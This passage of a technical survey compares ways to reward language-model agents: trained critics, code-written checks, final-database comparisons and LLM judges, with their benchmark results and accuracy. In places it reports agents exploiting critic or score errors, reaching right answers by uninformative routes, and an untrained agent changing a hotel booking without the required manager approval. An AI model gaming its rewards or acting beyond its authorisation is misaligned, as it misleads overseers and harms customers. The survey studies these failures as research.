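A critique can also help an agent succeed at a second attempt, which then becomes training material. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICRL* that training on this attempt may teach the agent to succeed only when it has a critique, because the agent wrote the attempt with the critique in its prompt.

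Their remedy is to remove the critique from the prompt and give each token of the second attempt the weight

$$w_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid q,\, c,\, y_{<t})}$$

where $q$ is the task, $c$ is the critique and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $y_t$. Suppose a critique warns the refund agent that the kettle arrived in April. With the warning, the agent writes "April" with probability 0.8, and without it, with probability 0.02. The word gets a weight of 0.025, while a word that is equally likely either way gets a weight of 1.

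The words that the critique changed most count least, but the critique makes "April" appear 40 times as often, so the two effects roughly cancel. On average, the agent gets about the same update as it would from unaided attempts, though it encounters rare successes much sooner. The correction is only approximate because it treats each token separately and caps large weights.

One model learns to act as both agent and critic, with a different prompt for each role. As the critic, it receives a reward of 1 if the next attempt succeeds, and otherwise a reward equal to the improvement in the attempt's score. A critique can therefore earn the full reward without identifying the real fault, as long as the next attempt succeeds. Training computes advantages separately for the two roles because their rewards are on different scales.

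The table shows success rates for agents based on Qwen3-8B. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, and the last column averages four sets of questions that require several searches. Critique-GRPO, an earlier method, also learns from critiques but does not train its critic.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.5% | 71.5% | 33.0% |
| Critique-GRPO | 90.5% | 73.5% | 36.4% |
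| ICRL without the token weights | 88.0% | 73.0% | 35.8% |
| ICRL | 90.5% | 76.0% | 37.5% |

Using critiques clearly helped, but ICRL's lead over Critique-GRPO is small and disappears without the token weights. Training also made the critic concise. When the trained agent retried failed ALFWorld tasks, critiques from its own model raised its success rate to 95.0%. Critiques from the larger Qwen3-32B raised it to 94.5% but were about nine times as long.

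### Critics that go stale

Critique-Guided Improvement, the method in *The Lighthouse of Language* (2025), trains a critic on expert critiques of individual steps. The critic assesses an action the agent proposes and suggests a revision, and the agent then revises the action. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues describe this critic as a fixed supervisor and argue, as ARCO's developers do, that such a critic falls behind as the agent's mistakes change.

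ECHO trains a separate critic alongside the agent. The agent attempts a task once and receives the benchmark's official score. The critic reads the attempt, the score and the scoring criteria, then writes eight critiques. The agent makes eight new attempts, each with one critique in its prompt. GRPO trains the agent by comparing the new attempts, and trains the critic by comparing how much each attempt improved on the original.

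If a critique helps raise the score from $s_o$ to $s_r$, the critic earns

$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}$$

An improvement from 0.9 to 0.95 receives a reward of 0.29, whereas one from 0.1 to 0.15 receives 0.05. Li and colleagues chose this formula to encourage critiques that fix the last small faults. GRPO removes part of the effect because all eight critiques concern the same attempt, so subtracting the group's mean cancels the original attempt's score, $s_o$. The logarithm still widens the gaps near the top of the scale. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the gap between 0.9 and 1 is 25% of the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 on the plain scale, but 63% of it after the logarithm. Using plain improvements instead lowered a 4-billion-parameter agent's score by 3.3 points on WebShop and 4.3 on SciWorld, a simulator of science experiments.

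The critiques changed as that agent learned. On WebShop, the share of critiques that gave general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late. The share that pinpointed an error rose from 13% to 42%, even though the critic was instructed not to cite particular replies. Li and colleagues then repeated the training with the critic's weights frozen.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch (questions) |
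|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| ECHO, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

On ALFWorld and SciWorld, the agent did worse with the frozen critic than with no critic. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, this happened only on SciWorld. But a critic frozen from the start never learns to critique these tasks, so it may have done harm because it went stale or because it was never good. Training the critic and freezing it halfway through would separate the two explanations. The training curves give some support to staleness, since on WebShop the agent with the frozen critic did well at first and then fell behind.

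The critiques also make the agent's second attempts more effective. Late in WebShop training, a second attempt raised the average score by 7.5 points with a critique and 0.2 points without one. ECHO took 11% to 25% longer to train than GRPO.

Unlike ICRL, ECHO leaves the critique in the prompt when it trains the agent on the new attempts, and doesn't correct for this. It also depends on the official score at every stage. Li and colleagues warn that if the score is biased, both the critic and the agent may learn to exploit the bias.

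### Predicting the outcome in words

The Natural Language Actor-Critic (NLAC) of Hong and colleagues gives a value function's job to a model that writes. An ordinary value function can learn from a single step, without waiting for the attempt to end, through a rule called the Bellman backup:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

The estimate for the current action moves toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next action. NLAC replaces the estimates with descriptions of the future:

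$$d_t \;\leftarrow\; B(r_t,\, s_{t+1},\, d_{t+1})$$

Here $d_{t+1}$ is the model's description of what will happen after the next state, and $B$ is a prompt that has the model combine that description with the reward and the new state into one summary. The prompt puts more emphasis on the immediate future instead of using a numerical discount.

Suppose the refund agent has just told the customer that the kettle qualifies for a refund. The model might predict that the agent will issue the refund, break the 30-day rule and receive no reward. The backup trains the model to predict the same failure one step earlier, when the agent misreads the date. Over many updates, the model learns to predict later failures from the actions that cause them.

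The same model then reads a predicted future, writes a critique of the action, and uses the critique to write a better action. It learns to produce the better action without the critique through ordinary imitation at full weight. Hong and colleagues consider it an advantage that a critique can lead to actions the agent would rarely try, whereas ICRL's weights reduce the influence of each such action. But the agent also imitates bad revisions at full weight. Their proof that the method reaches the best policy assumes that revision reliably improves actions, which they admit is a strong assumption.

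The agents were trained on 20 Questions, a guessing game, and on 2,500 retail scenarios in the style of τ-bench. The customer-service agents were then tested on 500 new retail scenarios and 500 airline ones. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs. "Choosing" means the agent samples several actions and imitates the one with the best critique, without rewriting that action.

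| Model and training | 20 Questions | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 18.4% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, choosing | 24.2% | 29% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NLAC | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B, PPO | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B, GRPO | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B, choosing | 31.4% | 51% | 36% |
| QwQ-32B, NLAC | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

On retail tasks, rewriting the action scored 13 points higher than choosing one for the smaller model, which suggests that identifying a better action is valuable. The advantage was smaller for the larger model. On mathematics, where the agent acts only once and there is no later step to predict, NLAC was not the best method for either model.

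NLAC's written critiques predicted success less well than a numerical value function trained on the same attempts. Hong and colleagues had another model convert the critiques into probabilities of success, which explained 33% of the variation in retail outcomes, compared with 41% for the value function. The critiques' benefit seems to come from guiding revisions.

NLAC can also reuse old attempts, and it performed about as well when half of each batch came from earlier ones. It learns even from groups in which every attempt fails, which many GRPO systems discard. Hong and colleagues estimate that these two features together reduce the number of attempts needed on τ-bench by up to a factor of nine.

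### Language labels and matched numbers

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared written critiques fairly with numerical scores by giving two learners the same judgements, one as text and the other as numbers. The learners were small networks, rather than language agents, that control simulated robots and vehicles by imitating recorded demonstrations, some expert and some poor.

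Hand-written code labels each action with a few phrases about progress on the task, the quality of the action and how to move. A small language model learns to predict the label from the situation and the action. Its weights then stay fixed while the control network trains on an ordinary imitation loss plus

$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \mathrm{mean}\big[\log p(l \mid s, a^{E}) - \log p(l \mid s, \hat{a})\big]\Big)$$

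where $l$ is the label of the expert's action $a^{E}$ in situation $s$, and $\hat{a}$ is the network's own action. The loss is positive when the network's actions make the expert's labels less likely than the expert's own actions do. The researchers also built one version that reduces each label to a single reward and another that reduces it to three categories.

The table shows success rates averaged over eight tasks, with five training runs per task. A simple network outputs an action directly, while a diffusion network produces one by gradually removing noise.

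| Training signal | Simple network | Diffusion network |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| With labels as one reward | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| With labels as three categories | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| With labels in words | 79.2% | 82.6% |

Training on words beat training on matched rewards by 5.9 and 4.6 points. The advantage of words over categories is less certain because, with the simple network, more than half of it comes from one task, hammering a nail, and categories did better on two of the other tasks.

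The labels also had to be accurate. On a task that involves putting a lid on a box, the simple network succeeded 80.4% of the time with labels from the hand-written code, 55.2% with labels from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 55.6% with randomly shuffled labels. o4-mini's labels matched the code's on only 19% of the descriptions of how to move. They became more useful with a larger label-predicting model, which let the diffusion network slightly outperform the one that used the code's labels. Still, most of the study's evidence for training on words depends on labels that programmers designed by hand, which is the kind of work that critics are supposed to replace.

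### Whether a number survives

Many methods keep an explicit numeric score alongside the written critique. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge supplies both a reward and written feedback. The feedback prompts a second attempt, and GRPO trains on the rewards of both attempts. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the task reward with a score for progress and written lessons from earlier attempts. Its agent beat GRPO by 18.3% on ALFWorld, but that comparison alone does not show how much the written lessons contributed.

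The methods that rely most on words also keep some numerical or yes-or-no judgement.

| Method | What survives | What it does | Knowledge the critic consults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFT | Right-or-wrong mark for each turn | Decides which turns to correct | Reference actions, evaluation criteria |
| ICRL | Task reward | Trains the agent and the critic | None |
| ECHO | Official score | Trains the agent and the critic, and appears in the critic's prompt | Scoring criteria |
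| NLAC | Task reward | Forms part of the future that the critic learns to predict | None beyond the agent's context |
| Language-critique imitation | Division into expert and other demonstrations | Decides which actions to imitate | None; hand-written code makes the labels |

Training on written feedback still requires deciding which behaviour is better. Someone or something must choose what an agent imitates, and a critic that learns needs a measure of whether its critiques help. CAFT comes closest to doing without a reward, since its update uses no score for the whole task, but its critic relied on reference actions prepared for each training task. None of the critics in the table consults a general manual or searches a document collection.

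*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) goes further by removing scores from training, but for single answers instead of trajectories. It trains a model on pairs of responses and feedback, much as an image generator learns from pictures and captions. An image generator can combine familiar captions to draw something it has never seen, such as a banana surfing on the ocean. Similarly, the model can combine what it learned from mixed reviews to produce an answer that would earn only praise. However, someone still has to decide which feedback counts as praise.

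## Critics compared and combined with checks written in code

Even where a useful reward is too hard to write by hand, which is the first premise of the argument for critics, a language model could write the reward code instead of judging every attempt.

### Models that write the checks

Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2023, used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 generated several candidates from the simulator's code, then revised the best one using the results of training robots on each. The final reward functions beat those written by human experts on most of the tasks. But comparing the candidates required an existing measure of success, so a person still had to define what counted as doing the task.

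*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that almost never succeed. Early in training, a small agent failed 96.5% of its attempts, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success, so they provided no training signal for GRPO. Yet when people and a strong model reviewed the failed attempts, they found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions. This count is generous because it includes commands that merely worked.

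TRCA turns these signals into rewards in three steps.

1. Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol reads a description of the environment's commands and feedback and writes 15 yes-or-no checks for the whole benchmark. Five detect useful new information, five detect invalid actions, and five detect completed parts of a task.
2. For each task, code fills in the blanks in the checks. If the task is to put a clean apple in the fridge, it fills in the apple, the cleaning and the fridge.
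3. After every action, code extracts facts from the environment's response and runs the checks on them.

No language model judges anything during training. The reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = 0.2\,F_t + 0.8\,B_t$$

where $F_t$ adds up the credit for every positive check that the action satisfies and subtracts a penalty for invalid actions. $B_t$ counts only positive checks that the attempt has not satisfied before. Suppose each of the five information checks is worth 0.2. If the refund agent looks up the delivery date and satisfies one of them, it earns 0.2. If it repeats the look-up and satisfies the check again, it earns only 0.04. This greatly reduces the incentive to repeat useful actions, which is a common fault of hand-written partial rewards.

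TRCA adds these rewards to the true outcome, then compares each step with other steps taken in similar situations. GiGPO, an earlier method, makes similar comparisons using only outcomes, so comparing TRCA with GiGPO gives the best available estimate of what the checks add. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs. GraphGPO is the strongest earlier method in the study.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B agent | WebShop, 1.5B agent | ALFWorld, 7B agent | WebShop, 7B agent |
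|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 75.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 83.8% |

TRCA's lead over GraphGPO is small on ALFWorld and larger on WebShop. Its lead over GiGPO may partly reflect a looser definition of "similar situations", which gives TRCA more steps to compare. The checks also speed up learning. On two-object household tasks, TRCA reached 69.2% after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400.

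These environments suit the method because they record what happened in a form that code can parse. When the evidence is ambiguous, a check stays off. Code would be worse at checking a requirement such as the customer's confirmation, which depends on wording. Zhang and colleagues did not have a language model apply the same 15 checks for comparison, so nobody knows how much less accurate the code is.

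### Comparing the final database

Microsoft's ThinkingBox uses a single programmatic check at the end of each task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sandbox in which an agent talks to a simulated user and changes business records through tools. Its benchmark has 507 tasks from an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consultancy's IT and HR desk. The rulebooks are 945 to 3,684 words long.

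Each task comes with starting records and one correct set of final records. Code compares the agent's final records with the correct ones, and any wrong, missing or extra change fails the attempt. The agent can take any route to the correct result. Reviewers made sure that an agent that does nothing fails, which avoids the flaw in τ-bench. In the kettle case, the correct records could require a ticket marked as solved with a refusal as the reason.

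Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 other tasks, using eight attempts per group and a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, they measured how often the model succeeded on each candidate task and dropped those it almost always passed or almost always failed, because such tasks seldom produce groups with mixed results. They also replaced groups in which every attempt earned the same reward.

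Average success on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The biggest gain was on the bank's tasks, from 47.9% to 62.4%, and the smallest was in retail, from 64.0% to 67.9%. The trained model scored higher than GPT-6 Astra (58.3%) but lower than Claude Opus 5 (66.5%). A smaller update to the older Qwen3.6-27B raised its score from 32.9% to 53.2%.

Training also made the agent more dependable. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, compared with 241 for Claude Opus 5. In one task, a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20.

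The agent learned to follow this rule although no critic compared its trajectories with the rulebook. People had already applied the rulebook when they worked out the correct final records for each task. ThinkingBox therefore still depends on written knowledge, but people interpret that knowledge once per task, whereas a critic interprets it again for every attempt.

### ThinkingBox's case against judges

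Only 30 of the 507 tasks use a language model as a judge, and only to answer narrow questions about the agent's final message. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a guest who wants a quiet room. Code checks that the request appears in the booking and that the ticket is solved. A language model then judges, yes or no, whether the agent said the room was subject to availability, because an agent can word this in many ways.

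Li and colleagues chose not to use judges on every task because the verdicts would vary with the judge. They also show that failed attempts often look finished. Of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% ended cleanly after the agent had changed at least one record, and in 67% the last tool response also contained no error. A grader that relied on these signs would pass most of the failures.

However, a critic that reads the trajectory has much more evidence and could see, for instance, that the agent refunded money without approval. The study compares the database check with simple signs of completion, not with a language model that reads the rulebook, so it doesn't measure how many failures such a critic would miss.

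The database check also has two of the same gaps as τ-bench. In the 477 tasks without a judge, an agent can pass even if its final message misinforms the customer, and the final records alone do not show whether it asked for confirmation before making a change. Li and colleagues accept the first gap to get a consistent verdict.

The choice of tasks limits what ThinkingBox can show about how often reward functions are too hard to write. Its designers removed tasks whose outcomes code could not verify, and every remaining task has exactly one correct final state. This excludes requests that a good employee could resolve in several ways, where a critic might help most.

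Even with a deterministic check, the attempts depend on another language model, which plays the user. If that model invents an order number or an approval, a good attempt could fail even though the check works correctly. Automatic judges flagged 6.3% of 19,390 simulated user replies for claims that the task information and conversation did not support. Two people reviewed 60 of the flagged replies and agreed with about half of the flags.

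### When the route matters

The final database is a good basis for reward when the user wants correct records. In other tasks, the user needs what the agent gathered along the way. *RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) studies such a task and compares a reward from a language model with one from code.

Their agent searches a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links such as "located in" connect items such as the Eiffel Tower and Paris. The agent is a small neural network trained from scratch, not a language model. The researchers create each training question by hiding the direct link for one fact. The agent then moves from item to item, and another model uses the facts along its path to answer the question.

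The heuristic reward is 1 if the agent stops at a correct answer and 0 if it does not. The agent struggled to learn from this alone, so the researchers added a small reward for moving closer to the answer. But an agent can earn the full reward by reaching the correct answer through an uninformative route. For example, when asked who Srinivasa Ramanujan's academic adviser was, it could go from Ramanujan to the Hardy–Ramanujan formula and then to G. H. Hardy. Hardy is the correct answer, but nothing on this path shows that he was Ramanujan's adviser.

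In the other version, a language model reads the whole path at the end and decides whether the hidden fact follows from it. The reward is 1 if it does, 0.5 if the path is relevant but does not prove the fact, and 0 otherwise. This is close to a full reviewing critic, since the model checks a trajectory against a stored fact that serves as a reference answer.

The agent trained with the language model's reward scored better on most measures of question answering. Rewards from even a small language model matched or beat the heuristic. One measure was a rating by a language model that might share the preferences of the model that supplied the rewards, but standard text-matching scores also improved.

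RANGER supports the idea that some rewards are hard to write by hand. Code can easily check where a path ends, but deciding whether a chain of facts supports a conclusion requires understanding what the facts mean. However, the heuristic is a weak baseline, and the study does not test a more careful programmatic check, such as one that a language model wrote after seeing how agents exploited the first version.

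### A judge that chooses what to measure

Critics and code can also split a job between them. CriticSearch turns a critic's label for each search directly into credit for that step. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues point out in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that such labels may be wrong and that an agent may learn to exploit them. In their system, ProVer, a judge only chooses which part of an attempt to test.

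1. The agent attempts a task eight times. ProVer continues if at least one attempt succeeds but fewer than half do.
2. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, reads one successful attempt and searches the failed ones for common difficulties. It then picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
3. The system restores the environment to the moment just before those turns, and the agent continues from there eight times. It does the same from the moment just after them.
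4. If the agent succeeds more often from the later point, the difference in success rates becomes a bonus for the chosen turns.

Each token in those turns gets the advantage

$$A + \max(0,\; \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}})$$

where $A$ is the attempt's usual advantage and each $\hat V$ is the share of continuations that succeeded. Suppose three of eight attempts at a refund task succeed. ProVer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. If three of eight continuations succeed from before the order look-up and six of eight from after it, the look-up gets a bonus of 0.375, for a total of 1.0. The rest of the attempt keeps 0.625.

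This applies the test that the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommended for assigning credit to steps. A poor choice by the judge mostly wastes computation, because the size of the bonus depends on real outcomes. It can still do some harm, because eight continuations give a noisy estimate and ProVer ignores negative results. If the agent's true chance of success is 50% both before and after a useless step, luck alone produces a bonus 40% of the time, and the average bonus is about 0.10.

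The table shows success rates averaged over ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. CriticSearch and ProVer used the same judge model.

| Training | 2B agent | 4B agent |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| CriticSearch | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer with randomly chosen turns | Not tested | 59.7% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

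ProVer did no better than ordinary GRPO when it measured randomly chosen turns, so the measurements help only when the judge chooses turns well. On the search questions, 62.5% of the judge's choices led to a bonus, compared with 19.5% of random ones. ProVer also beat CriticSearch in five of the six combinations of agent and environment, which suggests that measuring a step is better than trusting a critic's label for it. The averages come from repeated tests of the same trained agents, so they do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

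Agents trained with the full GPT-5.4 as judge did worse than those trained with GPT-5.4 mini in all three environments. On ALFWorld, a 9-billion-parameter open model worked about as well as GPT-5.4 mini as judge. The judge cost 4 to 11 cents per update, and the agent generated 2% to 17% more text than with GRPO.

ProVer requires a programmatic check or another reliable measure of success, and an environment that the system can restore to an earlier state. A shop could meet the second requirement with simulated customers but not with real ones. The judge does not use stored documents, so the study tests only its reading of trajectories.

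### Adding expert criteria to automatic signals

Another combination adds a critic's score to one computed by code. Bansal, Amer and colleagues developed it at the investment company Vanguard (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026). They trained a small model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find better documents.

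They wanted to avoid groups in which all attempts earn the same reward. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward produces such a group with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts and a 10% chance of success, this is 43%, so they chose a graded reward.

In their method, experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades. The researchers turn the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the user's meaning, keeping important names and numbers, being specific, and being well formed. A language model scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Before training, the researchers check its scores against expert grades that they set aside. The reward is then

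$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\sum_c w_c\,\frac{s_c}{2}$$

where $s_c$ is the score on criterion $c$, $w_c$ is its weight, and $a$ sets the balance between code and critic. Code computes $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ from how high the useful passages rank in the search results, and lowers it if the rewrite drops important words or is badly formatted.

The combined reward varied within 44% of groups, while a pass-or-fail reward varied within 6.5%. The trained model placed useful passages in the top three results up to 6% more often than models trained on sparse rewards.

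The 44% figure measures how often the agent gets a signal, not whether the signal is right. Even random rewards would differ within nearly every group. Bansal and colleagues also report that all eight rewrites scored zero in 18.3% of groups under the pass-or-fail reward. If that figure and the 6.5% describe the same training, all eight rewrites succeeded in about three-quarters of groups. Much of the added signal would then come from ranking rewrites that already worked.

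It is also unclear how much the experts contributed, because the code's part of the reward is also graded and could separate many attempts on its own. The experiments used general questions with known answers, which the code looked for in the passages, so they do not test the harder case that motivated the method, financial questions for which only an expert can recognise a good result. The critic judged single rewrites, not whole trajectories.

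### Learning from code that people keep

In real use, evidence of success may arrive days after an agent has finished, if it arrives at all. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic trained on coding agents' work for real users. The researchers divided 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments, each from a user's request to the agent's declaration that the work was finished.

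They used two automatic signs of success. One was whether the project accepted the code change to which the segment contributed. The other, code survival, was the share of the segment's lines that remained in the final accepted change:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines still present}}{\text{lines the agent added or changed}}$$

Only 6% of segments had the first kind of label, and 4% had the second. To learn from the rest, the researchers had o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, mark each segment on up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing, misunderstood requests and user frustration. o3 read the conversation but was not told whether the code had survived. The researchers then trained a smaller critic to predict both the features and the outcomes.

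Critics needed training on real outcomes, since those trained only on benchmark attempts had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 on real work, slightly worse than chance. In benchmarks, faults such as incomplete work and insufficient testing lowered the success rate by 15 to 21 percentage points, but they were much weaker predictors of whether real users kept the code. Passing unit tests and satisfying users seem to depend on different things, so a critic whose scores match unit-test results may still be a poor guide to useful work.

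Code survival was a better training label than acceptance, even though it was rarer. Acceptance credits every contributing segment equally, including those whose code someone later replaced. Survival is also imperfect, because a user may keep mediocre code to save time or rewrite good code after changing plans.

When the trained critic chose among eight attempts at software tasks, its success rate was 15.9 percentage points higher than that of random choice, counting only tasks where the choice could matter. Using it to stop the search early reduced the number of attempts by 83%. Wang and colleagues also used the critic to select examples for imitation, but not as the reward in reinforcement learning, so their results do not show whether it would remain reliable if an agent were trained to raise its score. The critic does not use a rulebook, so adapting it to a new standard would require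 more training.

### Which reward suits which task

Code is the better source of reward when a task has one correct result and the system records it. ThinkingBox shows that more office work meets these conditions than the premise suggests, including tasks with long rulebooks. Critics are better when many results are acceptable, or when quality depends on what the agent said or how it reached its result. They can also compete where code works well, since DRACO's agents did at least as well as one trained on true outcomes.

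| Source of reward | Work before training | Cost during training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final records (ThinkingBox) | People prepare and review every task | Almost none | Ignores most of what the agent tells the user |
| Checks that a model writes (TRCA) | One model call per benchmark, plus code to read the environment | Almost none | Needs feedback that code can parse, and the true outcome |
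| Critic that scores every attempt (DRACO) | Little | About 17 cents per attempt | The agent may learn to exploit its errors |
| Judge that chooses what to measure (ProVer) | A programmatic check and an environment that can be restored | 4 to 11 cents per update, plus extra attempts | Rarely possible outside a simulator |
| Expert rubric added to code (Vanguard) | About 100 expert grades | One judgement per attempt | More signal is not always better signal |

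For a single training run, a critic may well be cheaper than preparing correct records in advance. ThinkingBox's main training run scheduled 7,200 attempts at 187 tasks, or about 38 per task. At DRACO's price, a critic would have cost roughly $6 to $7 per task, and an expert could hardly work out and check the correct records for that little. The records become better value with each further use, because they can score later models and test the finished agent at almost no extra cost.

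A check written in code misses the same faults every time, so developers can find those faults and extend the check. A critic may notice faults that nobody anticipated, but it can also miss obvious ones. The price comparison therefore matters only if the critic's verdicts are accurate enough to train on.

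## How accurately critics judge trajectories

The third premise of the argument for critics is that a model given the right text can tell good trajectories from bad ones. Researchers test this by comparing a critic's verdicts on recorded trajectories with labels from people or reliable code. In most of these recordings, the agents had not trained against the critic, so the results show its ordinary errors but not those that arise when agents train against it.

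### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a critic reviews 100 attempts at refund tasks, of which 30 are good. It passes 25 of the good attempts and 10 of the bad ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 85% |
| Precision | Share of passed attempts that are good | 71% |
| Recall | Share of good attempts that pass | 83% |
| False-pass rate | Share of bad attempts that pass | 14% |
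| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 77% |

Accuracy can flatter a critic, since one that failed every attempt here would still be 70% accurate. Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. If a share $\pi$ of attempts are good, and the critic has recall $r$ and false-pass rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If a critic's recall and false-pass rate stay the same, its precision is 96% when 80% of attempts are good, but only 23% when 5% are good. Its passes are therefore least trustworthy early in training and on hard tasks, where the agent rarely succeeds.

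Agreement with human labels has the same weakness as accuracy, so many studies also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels at random, each at its usual rate. In *AgentLTL*, a language-model judge and a formal check agreed on whether tool results supported the agent's answer in 77.6% of 1,917 trajectories. But the judge labeled only 6.4% of answers as supported and the check 20.9%, so chance alone would produce 75.4% agreement. Kappa was therefore only 0.09, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

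In training, false passes usually do more harm than false fails. A false pass rewards bad behaviour and makes it more common, which gives the critic more chances to repeat the error. False fails can suppress a valid way of doing a task, but the agent often has another way to pass.

### Web agents judged by experts

The usual starting point is *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), a benchmark of 1,302 trajectories. The trajectories come from four agents that attempted tasks from five web benchmarks. The tasks included making an offer on a listing and updating a schedule in office software. Six experts judged whether each attempt succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. On a subset of the trajectories, a second annotator agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

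The researchers then tested 12 judges. Most received the goal, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the final page. None had a manual or rulebook, so the benchmark tests only how well a model reads a trajectory.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own programmatic checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
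| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each judge passed had failed. The programmatic checks were more precise but rejected 44% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. Results also varied by type of task, with GPT-4o's precision at 94.6% on basic office tasks and 63.0% on tasks that depended on images.

Judges have since become stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer ones on 292 of the same trajectories, 32% of them successful. The language-model judges had a precision of 77% to 89% but a recall of only 35% to 65%, which implies that they passed at most about 9% of the failed attempts. Kev-4B, a small specialised model, had the best F1 at 75.0%, but its precision of 65.3% and recall of 88.0% imply that it passed about 22% of the failed attempts. A stricter judge would be a safer source of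 examples to imitate, despite its lower F1. The judges saw no screenshots and only the first 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step, which may partly explain why they missed so many successes.

Side effects remain hard to detect. In 2025, a GPT-4o mini judge was right only about 7% of the time when it reported one. The newer judges' F1 on side effects was 27% to 34%, though only 19 of the trajectories contained any. Rulebook violations may also be hard to detect, because many of them are likewise wrong actions on the way to an acceptable result, such as issuing a legitimate refund without the customer's confirmation.

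### Phone tasks and customer service

Judges do better on phone tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on 931 trajectories. On the five benchmarks with at least 100 trajectories each, the best judge was 88% to 95% accurate. A judge chosen for its results on the other benchmarks was at most 4.5 points less accurate than the best one, so developers can pick a reasonable judge for a new set of tasks without labelling those tasks first. When judges missed a success, it was often because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot, or because the change, such as a deleted database entry, was not visible on the screen.

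Explicit criteria seem to help critics judge accurately. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge with a rubric matched the human label on 95.7% of criteria and 97.0% of overall verdicts (kappa 0.94) for 100 phone trajectories. Only one person labelled each trajectory, so the study did not measure how often people agree with each other.

Judges agree much less when they also have to explain a failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet reviewed 150 recorded attempts and classified each failure as the fault of the agent, the programmatic check or the task itself. They disagreed about the verdict or the category in 74 cases.

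*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the refund example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated customer-service trajectories from τ²-bench, and the researchers used AUC to measure how well its ratings separated successes from failures. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Agent being judged | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
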